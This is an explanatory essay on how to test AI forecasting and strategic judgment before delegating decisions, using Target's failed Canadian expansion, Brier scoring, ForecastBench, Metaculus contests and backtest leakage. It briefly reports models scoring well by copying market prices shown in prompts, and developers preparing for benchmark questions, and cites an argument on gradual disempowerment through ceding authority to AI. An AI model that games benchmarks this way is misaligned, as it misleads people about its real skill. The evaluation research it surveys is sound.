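# How to test an AI system's strategic judgment before delegating decisions to it

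## Why strategic judgment is hard to verify

Strategic judgment means choosing among large, hard-to-reverse courses of action under uncertainty. Examples include deciding whether a company should enter a foreign market, whether a foundation should commit ten years of money to one programme, or whether a government should change a policy that people have planned their lives around. Organizations have started asking AI systems for advice on such choices, and some have started letting the systems make them. Researchers and firms have tried to assess the systems' judgment beforehand with forecasting tournaments, tests on past events, simulations, live business trials and panels of experts. All these methods face difficulties that long predate AI.

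Much of what AI systems do is easier to check than strategic judgment. For example, people can run a program to see whether it crashes. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) contrasts building technology, which typically gets good feedback from experience, with forecasting, policy development and geopolitical strategy, which mostly don't. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) draws a similar line between strategy and chess or protein folding, where the objective is fixed and people can verify a solution. Executives, by contrast, act on assessments that nobody can validate until long after the choice.

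Strategic judgment is hard to verify partly because so much else depends on a strategic choice. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that optimally guides the other choices. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* distinguishes strategic decisions by their interdependence with the organization's other current decisions, the decisions of outsiders such as competitors, and later decisions.

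A track record is a complete, dated list of a system's forecasts or recommendations, fixed before the outcomes and scored against them. Delegation means letting a system's recommendation take effect without a person independently judging it, even if a manager signs it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people usually delegate to AI before they know which problems will come up, and that a more capable system will also run into different problems. A track record on last year's decisions is therefore evidence about next year's only to the extent that the two are similar.

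People may also hand over decisions to AI systems without anyone deciding on the handover as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition will push firms to cede authority to AI systems step by step, and that this could erode human influence over the economy. If they are right, evidence about the systems' judgment has to exist before each step, because firms that hold back may no longer be competitive.

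### Target goes to Canada

In 2011 the American discount retailer Target, which had never run stores abroad, paid $1.8 billion for the leases of Zellers, a declining Canadian chain. According to Canadian Grocer's *What really happened to Target Canada?* (2016), which draws on interviews with close to 30 former employees, the company planned to open 124 stores by the end of 2013 and expected a profit within the first year. In January 2015 Target announced that it would stop operating stores in Canada (Target, 2015), and its subsidiary filed for creditor protection the same morning.

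Suppose Target's board had asked an AI system in 2011 whether to expand into Canada. Could the board have known how far to trust the answer, and could it have learned afterwards whether the answer was good?

Companies make few decisions of this kind, so there was almost no evidence to check beforehand. Target had no earlier foreign entries on which to test an adviser, human or artificial. It had a long run of success at home, and Canadian Grocer quotes a former employee as saying that "the company had never really failed before", but running American stores well is different from choosing a country to expand into. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations turn such rare events into interpretations of history, and describes a tension between the need to agree on an interpretation and the need to get it right.

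The results of Target's expansion into Canada also came late. *Target says it will pull out of Canada after failed expansion* (Kell, 2015) reports losses of $122 million in 2011, $369 million in 2012, $941 million in 2013 and $627 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2014. The board could learn little from the losses in the first two years, because the first store opened only in March 2013. When the new chief executive, Brian Cornell, closed the business, he could see no realistic way to make a profit before 2021. If Target had stayed, it would have taken at least ten years to learn whether the 2011 decision paid off.

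Accounts of what caused the failure also differ. *Why Target failed in Canada* (Wahba, 2015) lists shabby stores in the wrong neighbourhoods, empty shelves, and a price war with Walmart. Former employees put much of the blame for the empty shelves on the inventory software, in which product data were accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. Charlie O'Shea, a retail analyst at Moody's, told the Star Tribune that it was "an execution failure from start to finish", and noted that Walmart and Lowe's had found some success in Canada. When an employee asked what the company should have done differently, Gregg Steinhafel, Target's chief executive at the time of the launch, said he would have renegotiated the lease deal.

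If O'Shea is right, an adviser who recommended Canada may have judged the market correctly, and others then carried out the plan badly. But it's doubtful that anyone can separate the plan from its execution here. Because Target bought all the leases at once, it had to open quickly or pay rent on closed stores. In its hurry, Target chose ready-made software that nobody in the company understood, and junior staff had to rush to enter details of some 75,000 products. A good adviser might have foreseen all of this in 2011, but one who foresaw none of it might still have opposed the expansion for a bad reason and appeared to have good judgment.

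Finally, nobody saw what the rejected options would have brought. Doug Stephens, a retail consultant, told Wahba that Target should have opened fewer but better stores. He may be right, but no one tried it. Staying out is even harder to assess. Walmart had offered to buy Zellers before Target stepped in, but later backed out, so if Target had stayed out, it might later have faced a stronger Walmart in Canada or found the market still open. There is even less evidence when a board follows advice to stay out, because then there are no Canadian results at all. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcome data exist only for the cases in which a person chose a certain option, as in bail courts, where only released defendants can fail to appear.

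### Good decisions that end badly

A board might judge its adviser by how things turned out, as people readily do. Psychologists call this outcome bias when the outcome adds nothing to what people already know about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of those who have it. The students gave the choice an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information both times and the choice was therefore equally sound.

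The earlier study had only twenty students, and each of them saw both endings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. They rated the decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a larger gap than in the earlier study. The gap persisted among people who said that outcomes should not count.

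Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to delegation. Each subject imagined a fellow student drawing cards for both of them from a choice of two decks, with each winning $20 if the card was red. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black ones, and the mix in the other, the "mystery deck", was unknown. In one version, the student draws red from the mystery deck, switches to the ordinary one and wins again. The switch is a mistake, because drawing a red card is a reason to think the mystery deck holds more red than black. In the other version, the student draws black from the mystery deck, sensibly switches and loses again. Subjects then said how willing they were to let the student make further choices for them. After the two wins, 13 became more willing and one less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 less willing. Subjects therefore tended to favor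 delegating to the student who chose badly but won over the one who chose well but lost.

Observers can also mistake luck for skill when they judge whole companies. *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) compared the records of American firms from 1965 to 2008 with what a purely random process would produce. More firms performed well over the long term than chance would explain, so skill or some other lasting advantage probably exists. But chance alone produced enough apparently great firms to mislead many people who study them.

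Outcomes are still useful evidence in some cases. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a fair clue to the quality of a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that evaluators can learn something about the odds from the results of a sequence of similar decisions. For a single decision, they suggest reviewing it from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. That requires someone who can recognize good strategic reasoning, usually an expert, and experts' own record is uncertain. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that an AI system's agreement with experts is not equivalent to strategic success, and Csaszar and colleagues add that close agreement could come from shared biases. The alternative is to collect many outcomes and score them.

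### Scoring forecasts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about nearly everything, and he collected predictions from them that events could confirm or refute (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The specialists did barely better than chance. Testers now put such questions to AI systems, and the best specialised ones score about as well as superforecasters, people whom researchers select for their top records in forecasting tournaments.

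The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Imagine an adviser who in 2011 put three probabilities about Target on record:

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 Canadian stores open by the end of 2013 | 90% | 1 | 0.01 |
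| A profit in the first year of operations | 60% | 0 | 0.36 |
| An announced withdrawal before the end of 2015 | 10% | 1 | 0.81 |

The adviser's average score is 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question, even though the adviser's forecasts would have looked reasonable in 2011. A more pessimistic adviser who answered 90%, 30% and 30% would have scored 0.20. It would be rash to hire the second adviser over the first on that basis, because the outcomes for profit and withdrawal both depended on the same problem, empty shelves.

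Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to 100% gives an expected score of 0.30, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes p and states q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. If the score used the absolute difference instead, the forecaster who believes 70% would do better to state 100%, with an expected penalty of 0.30 rather than 0.42.

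A low Brier score depends partly on calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. Suppose 30% of retailers' foreign entries make money within five years. A forecaster who gives every entry this base rate of 30% will be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a promising country from a hopeless one. That forecaster scores 0.21, so an AI system that also scores 0.21 on these entries has not shown that it adds anything. For events that happen 5% of the time, always forecasting the base rate scores about 0.05, which looks even better. A Brier score means little until it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate on the same questions.

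### Forecasts of what a decision would do

Even an excellent forecaster may answer the wrong question. A board deciding whether to enter a market needs to know what will happen if it enters and if it stays out. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden therefore rates forecasts that depend on events one can affect as even more helpful than plain forecasts. These forecasts are of two kinds, which people easily confuse. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some event happens. A causal forecast estimates how taking an action would change the outcome.

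They come apart when the reasons for acting also affect the result. Suppose a retailer tends to expand when the economy is strong. Strong and weak economies are equally likely, and the retailer enters a foreign market in 80% of strong ones and 20% of weak ones. The chance that its total profits rise over the following five years is:

| | Enters | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong economy | 60% | 70% |
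| Weak economy | 20% | 30% |

Entering lowers the chance by ten points whether the economy is strong or weak. But a forecaster who doesn't know the state of the economy should give a higher conditional forecast for entering. If the retailer enters, the economy is probably strong, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. If it stays out, the economy is probably weak, so the correct forecast is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%. Both forecasts would be well calibrated over many cases, but a board that read them as advice would enter and make itself worse off. The causal forecasts are 40% for entering and 50% for staying out.

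Testers can score a conditional forecast whenever its condition comes true, and drop it otherwise. A causal forecast is harder to score because it compares the outcome of making a choice with the outcome of not making it, and testers only ever see one of the two. A large experiment that assigned the choice at random could estimate the average effect, but retailers don't randomly choose which countries to enter.

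### How many decisions a test would take

Even if every decision could eventually be judged clearly right or wrong, how long would it take to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin flip?

The tester has to fix two risks. One is the risk of passing a coin-flipper by luck, for which 5% is the conventional limit (a one-sided 5% test). The other is the risk of failing an adviser who really is right 60% of the time. If the test is to pass that adviser in 80% of cases, statisticians say that it has 80% power. On the normal distribution these two choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of independent decisions needed is approximately

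n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153.

The adviser would have to get about 87 of the 153 right. At four strategic decisions a year, which is a lot for most companies, that takes 38 years. The size of the adviser's advantage matters enormously:

| Adviser is right | Decisions needed to tell from 50% | Years at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | about 620 | 155 |
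| 60% | 153 | 38 |
| 70% | 37 | 9 |
| 80% | 15 | 4 |

A few years would thus be enough to identify an outstanding adviser, but not one who is merely useful, and a 60% adviser could still be worth a great deal when the stakes run to billions. Stopping the test after ten years and 40 decisions doesn't help much, because it would pass a true 60% adviser only about one time in three. If an adviser is thought equally likely to be a 60% adviser or no better than chance, a single success raises the probability of the former from 50% to only about 55%.

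Finnveden argues for starting early because trust and reputation take a long time to build. There are ways to shorten the wait, but they all measure something slightly different from strategic judgment.

One way to shorten the test is to ask more questions about each decision. Ten forecasts about one market entry tend to be right or wrong together, so they count as fewer than ten decisions. If m questions have a correlation of r with each other, they carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.7, which cuts the 38 years to about 14, provided the adviser is also right 60% of the time on these questions. At that correlation, adding more questions can't reduce the time below about 11 or 12 years. The questions that are easy to add are about opening dates, exchange rates or a rival's prices, and an adviser could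 forecast all of them well and still recommend the wrong country.

Scoring the adviser's stated probabilities can save more time if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose an adviser with 60% accuracy states 90% confidence on a quarter of its decisions and is right on nine in ten of them, but states 50% on the rest and is right on half. Counting right and wrong answers gives every decision equal weight, so chance results on the second group obscure the adviser's skill on the first. Under the Brier score, a stated 50% earns 0.25 whatever happens, which removes that noise, and eight confident calls are enough to reach the same 5% significance level and 80% power. Those eight would turn up within about 32 decisions, or eight years. However, the tester has to turn each decision into an event with a yes-or-no answer, such as a profit by a certain date. The score then leaves out the size of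 any loss and its effect on the business at home, so a mistake over billions is penalized no more than one over a trivial sum.

An AI system can also advise far more companies at once than a human consultant could. Thirty-eight companies making four decisions each would supply nearly the whole sample in one year. The results would still take years to arrive, and one recession could cause most of the ventures to fail, so the 152 decisions would provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones. The companies would also have to be similar enough for success at one to suggest likely success at another.

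The remaining option is to score early indicators instead of the final result, but Target's experience in Canada shows that these can be misleading. Canadian Grocer recounts that more customers than expected came in the first days after the opening, which encouraged the company. According to Kell's figures, Canadian sales rose 90% in the first nine months of fiscal 2014, while the business lost $627 million. Some early signs correctly indicated trouble. By the autumn of 2012, before any store had opened, an internal team had found that most of the company's product data were wrong. Using such signs to test judgment would require knowing in advance which of them predict the final result, and that takes a collection of past market entries with known outcomes.

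## Forecasting tournaments between AI systems and expert humans

Organizers of forecasting tournaments make up for the shortage of outcomes by asking every entrant hundreds of short questions. The approach grew out of Tetlock's research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which he scored tens of thousands of probabilities from 284 people paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. Simple statistical extrapolation beat these experts. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one.

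From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, held a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of several thousand volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. After each year, they named the top 2% of their forecasters "superforecasters". According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of superforecasters reached the top 2% again the next year. By luck alone, only about 2% of them would have. So forecasting skill persists, at least on questions of the same kind, and a good past score is a reason to trust a forecaster's next answers.

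### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, runs ForecastBench, a continuous tournament for AI systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and public data series. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. The other half are "market questions", which come from four platforms where people bet on events or post probabilities. An example is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

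Nobody knows the answers when the systems forecast, so this is a prospective test. That rules out temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) finds this problem in many tests on past events. The institute waits 50 days before ranking a system, because rankings based on fewer results are unreliable. Some questions run for up to ten years, but the ones that have resolved so far are mostly short-term.

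The comparison has much less data from humans than from AI systems. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. Raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier set, so the institute adjusts them for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is about −0.017. On the newer and larger pool of questions, the market scores about 0.077, so an AI system would have to score about 0.060 to match the superforecasters. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them.

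The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that beating the market by a given margin was as hard in 2024 as it is now. If traders have improved since then, perhaps by using AI systems, the method understates what the newer systems can do. The overall score also weights the two kinds of question equally, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

### The parity result and the frozen baseline

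In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026. By March 2026, the trend line in Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* put that date in the spring of 2027. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey from that winter, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

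It happened sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives the final probability. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. On market questions alone, Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters.

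The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that rankings could shift as more questions resolved, and that the systems' confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days later. The company grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline frozen in 2024. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomized experiments in Tetlock's project had found that teams beat individuals. An earlier company post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight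 superforecasters answered each question under severe time pressure, whereas even the company's smallest commissions use 16 or more. AI developers can now study how the dataset questions are made and prepare for them.

These are good reasons to read "parity" as parity with the median of a few hurried individuals two years earlier, but they don't show that a rested team would win today. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects that round's human baseline to go out of date as well unless the format changes. It would prefer a continuous contest in which people and machines update their forecasts on questions that real decision-makers have proposed.

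Good Judgment also pointed to another tournament, in which professional forecasters had beaten AI systems "by a large margin" every time. That fairly described the results through mid-2025, but the margin has since almost disappeared.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete with ten professionals picked for their records on its site. Its design addresses much of Good Judgment's complaint. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus gave the professionals 99 questions that the bots also had to answer. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. It chose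 the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means a tie. If the Pros gave an event a 70% chance, the bots gave it 60%, and it happened, the bots score about −15.

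| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The evidence for a gap was strong in the second quarter of 2025, when Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001. A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave 50% to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it 41%. At the summer 2026 score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 49.9%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for that gap.

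The near-tie is between two teams, and single bots do worse. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An organization that buys one system because "AI matches the professionals" may get something noticeably weaker than the team that achieved that result.

The platform's other contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone and gets new questions every week (Metaculus, 2026). In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that people came first and second in the spring 2026 season, which had about fifty questions, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. In August, partway through the summer season, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, likens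 such results to exhibition matches. That seems right, because with fifty questions and many entrants, whoever finishes first has probably been lucky as well as skilled.

### Why a tie is hard to prove

Statisticians calculate a p-value by assuming that the two sides are equally good, so a p-value of 0.935 doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the bots and the Pros are equally good. A test with very few questions would also find "no significant difference" between most pairs of forecasters, because it would have too little data to detect a real difference.

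The confidence interval is more informative. The summer gap and its p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a bot team anywhere from about 6.5 points worse than the Pros to 6 points better. Such intervals are wide partly because the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the Pros give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens. The bots lose 230 points on that question, which lowers the average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, nine times the summer gap.

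To show that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes, a tester has to decide beforehand on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Suppose a company doesn't care about differences of less than 5 points, so that where the Pros gave 50%, the bots would need to give at least 47.6%. The spring result just passes, since its interval runs from −4.9 to 2.4. The summer result fails because its interval is wider, even though the average gap was smaller.

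ForecastBench has the same difficulty on the human side, where a small, fixed set of resolved market questions limits precision no matter how many more questions the AI systems answer. An overall tie can also hide differences between kinds of question. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, but only Cassi and one anonymous entry did so on market questions. A company that cares about unusual events would want to know the market-question result.

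Still, many buyers don't need a system to match the Pros. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A system a few points behind the Pros is a large improvement for a company that would otherwise rely on a manager's guess rather than commission a forecast.

### Copying the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events. But on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, entrants see the market's forecast before they give theirs. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of roughly 36%, which reflects what many traders know. An entrant that repeats this estimate will get a good Brier score without doing any research.

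Bastani and colleagues found that some models' forecasts closely followed the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the top AI system on market questions, ahead of several newer models.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) measures how much seeing the market price improves AI forecasts. It uses the institute's Brier Index, which converts a Brier score into 100 × (1 − √score), so that always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The institute runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. They typically scored only 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, more than the models typically scored with it.

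Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, had beaten the market. Some would appear to do so by luck in that many tests, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better. Beating the market was slightly harder than beating the price in the prompt, because the benchmark scores entrants against the price on the day their forecasts are due, about ten days later. Even so, 75% of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price they saw.

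Two entries beat the market when each is tested on its own: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that it's fair to leave these p-values uncorrected because other people had singled out both entries weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard, and the highest of several hundred entries probably had some luck. Results on new questions would settle the matter better than further analysis of the old ones.

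Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the system copied it, because a well-informed forecaster would often arrive at the same number. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. But dependence on prices matters a great deal for delegation, because no market exists on whether one company's new warehouse will open on time or whether its rival will match a price cut. A system that scored well because of market prices would lose most of its advantage on the questions a board would ask it.

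Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters put the probability of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence, because a 92% forecast of something that happens scores only 0.006 worse on the Brier score than a 100% forecast, and one rate decision can't show whether the extra certainty was justified.

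### Adding information to the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still be useful, if it knows things that the market doesn't. Suppose someone averages the market's forecast m with a system's forecast a. For an outcome y, the squared error of the average is

((m + a)/2 − y)² = ½(m − y)² + ½(a − y)² − ¼(m − a)².

The last term improves the combined score when the two forecasts disagree. Suppose the market has a Brier score of 0.10 and the system a worse one of 0.12. If their forecasts typically differ by 25 percentage points, the average of the two forecasts has a score of 0.11 − 0.0625/4, or about 0.094, which is better than the market alone. If they typically differ by only five points, the average has a score of about 0.109, which is worse than the market alone. A system that only copies the market never differs from it, so averaging the two can't improve on the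 market's score.

The 2025 technical report on the AIA Forecaster, a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, compares the system's forecasts with prices on heavily traded prediction markets. The system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. Its forecasts therefore contained information that traders had missed or underweighted. In a live test on 64 markets, the system came close to the market's accuracy, but the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

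*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) is more pessimistic, finding across 25 ForecastBench rounds that the information models add to the market price stays near zero and doesn't grow with model size. In the one human round available, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The two findings can both be true because the AIA Forecaster is a specialised system that searches for evidence repeatedly, whereas many of the models on ForecastBench answer from a basic prompt with no access to news. For a buyer, how much a system adds to the information the organization already has is a better measure than its rank, but few leaderboards report it.

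### What tournament questions leave out

Tournament organizers need questions that resolve soon and whose answers anyone can check. Good Judgment complains that even some market questions amount to looking up statistics, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Many others are nearly settled when entrants see them. Dominus found that about half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues doubt more generally that performance on such tests carries over to real-world forecasting.

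Forecasts of AI progress give reason for caution. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open math problems, before the end of the year. AI then did so. One unlikely outcome proves little, but Alexander counts it among a series of forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Both human and AI forecasters rely on base rates, which mislead when the world is changing quickly, and that is often when organizations face their largest decisions.

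Boards also need conditional forecasts to know what effect their own choices would have. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary forecasts. Researchers there believed the systems had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark with a strategy game that they can replay to observe the effect of a single change.

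Causal forecasts are harder still, though AI systems may have an advantage there. In the earlier example of the retailer that tends to expand in strong economies, separate forecasts for strong and weak economies removed the error. A real decision might depend on ten such background conditions, each true or false, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. That is far more than a human team could work through, but feasible for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works. The method depends on someone listing the right conditions.

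De Neufville doubts that a single probability is much use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so. AI systems could help by answering dozens of follow-up questions in an afternoon. But tournaments don't score how well forecasters choose questions, and AI systems did this poorly in Good Judgment's trials. They assumed that nonexistent data was available, wrote ambiguous criteria and overlooked the political context that would have made a question useful. Good Judgment ran these trials itself and sells this kind of work, and more capable models may already do better.

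In 2011, tournament organizers might have asked whether Target would open 100 Canadian stores by the end of 2013, and a good forecaster would have said yes with some confidence. More useful questions would have been whether the product data would be accurate enough to keep the shelves full, or how the forecast would change if the company started with ten stores. But the organizers could have scored an adviser on those questions only if someone had thought to ask them.

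## Backtesting AI judgment on past events

In a backtest, the tester writes questions about events that have already happened and has an AI system forecast them as of an earlier date. The outcomes are known, so the tester can check the forecasts immediately. For example, an organization could describe Target's position in January 2011, ask the system what would happen if the company entered Canada, and compare the answer with the events of the next four years. It could do the same for hundreds of other market entries, mergers and product launches in the same afternoon.

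An organization could use decades of business history to test an AI system in a day on the 153 decisions needed to recognize an adviser who is right 60% of the time, and could repeat the test whenever its supplier released a new model. But the result is meaningful only if the system doesn't already know the outcomes, and a language model has usually read about them.

### How the future gets into the test

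Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which a backtest can reveal the answers to its questions. One is the choice of questions. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could only know the answer by 2025 if it was no. A system that knows the year of the test can therefore work out the answer without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, a tester in 2026 can use the question "Will Target have stores in Canada throughout the 2020s?" only because the stores have already closed.

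Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial to forecast for a similar reason. Testers can fix this by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed any of the possible answers by now, but this leaves them with fewer questions.

Some testers write their questions from news reports after the events, which creates a different problem. News reports rarely mention the many things that unsurprisingly didn't happen. A dataset by Dai and colleagues includes a question about whether a body would turn up inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is overly specific in this way, though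 they call the judgment subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

Web search can also expose a system to information from after the forecast date. Forecasting systems do better with recent news, so testers let them search the web and set the search engine to exclude anything published after that date. This filter works badly. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 resolved Metaculus questions and searched for pages from before each question opened. On Google, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

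Some pages had changed since their publication date. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a missile database dated 2017 that listed launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried the wrong date. A page can also reveal an answer by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and doesn't mention a war.

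El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much these pages help. They gave a model 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model's training data ended earlier. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With the pages that leaked most, it was 0.108. Because they chose questions with a known leak, the effect on an average question would be smaller. But the gap is far larger than the differences between leading systems on ForecastBench.

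Removing the bad pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because today's search engines also rank old pages by what has become important since. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic. Many AI systems find documents with an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers so that a program can find similar passages. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that an encoder trained on later text can leak information from after the forecast date, even if the forecasting model itself has read nothing from after that date. Frozen copies of the web and simpler search methods avoid some of this leakage but give worse search results.

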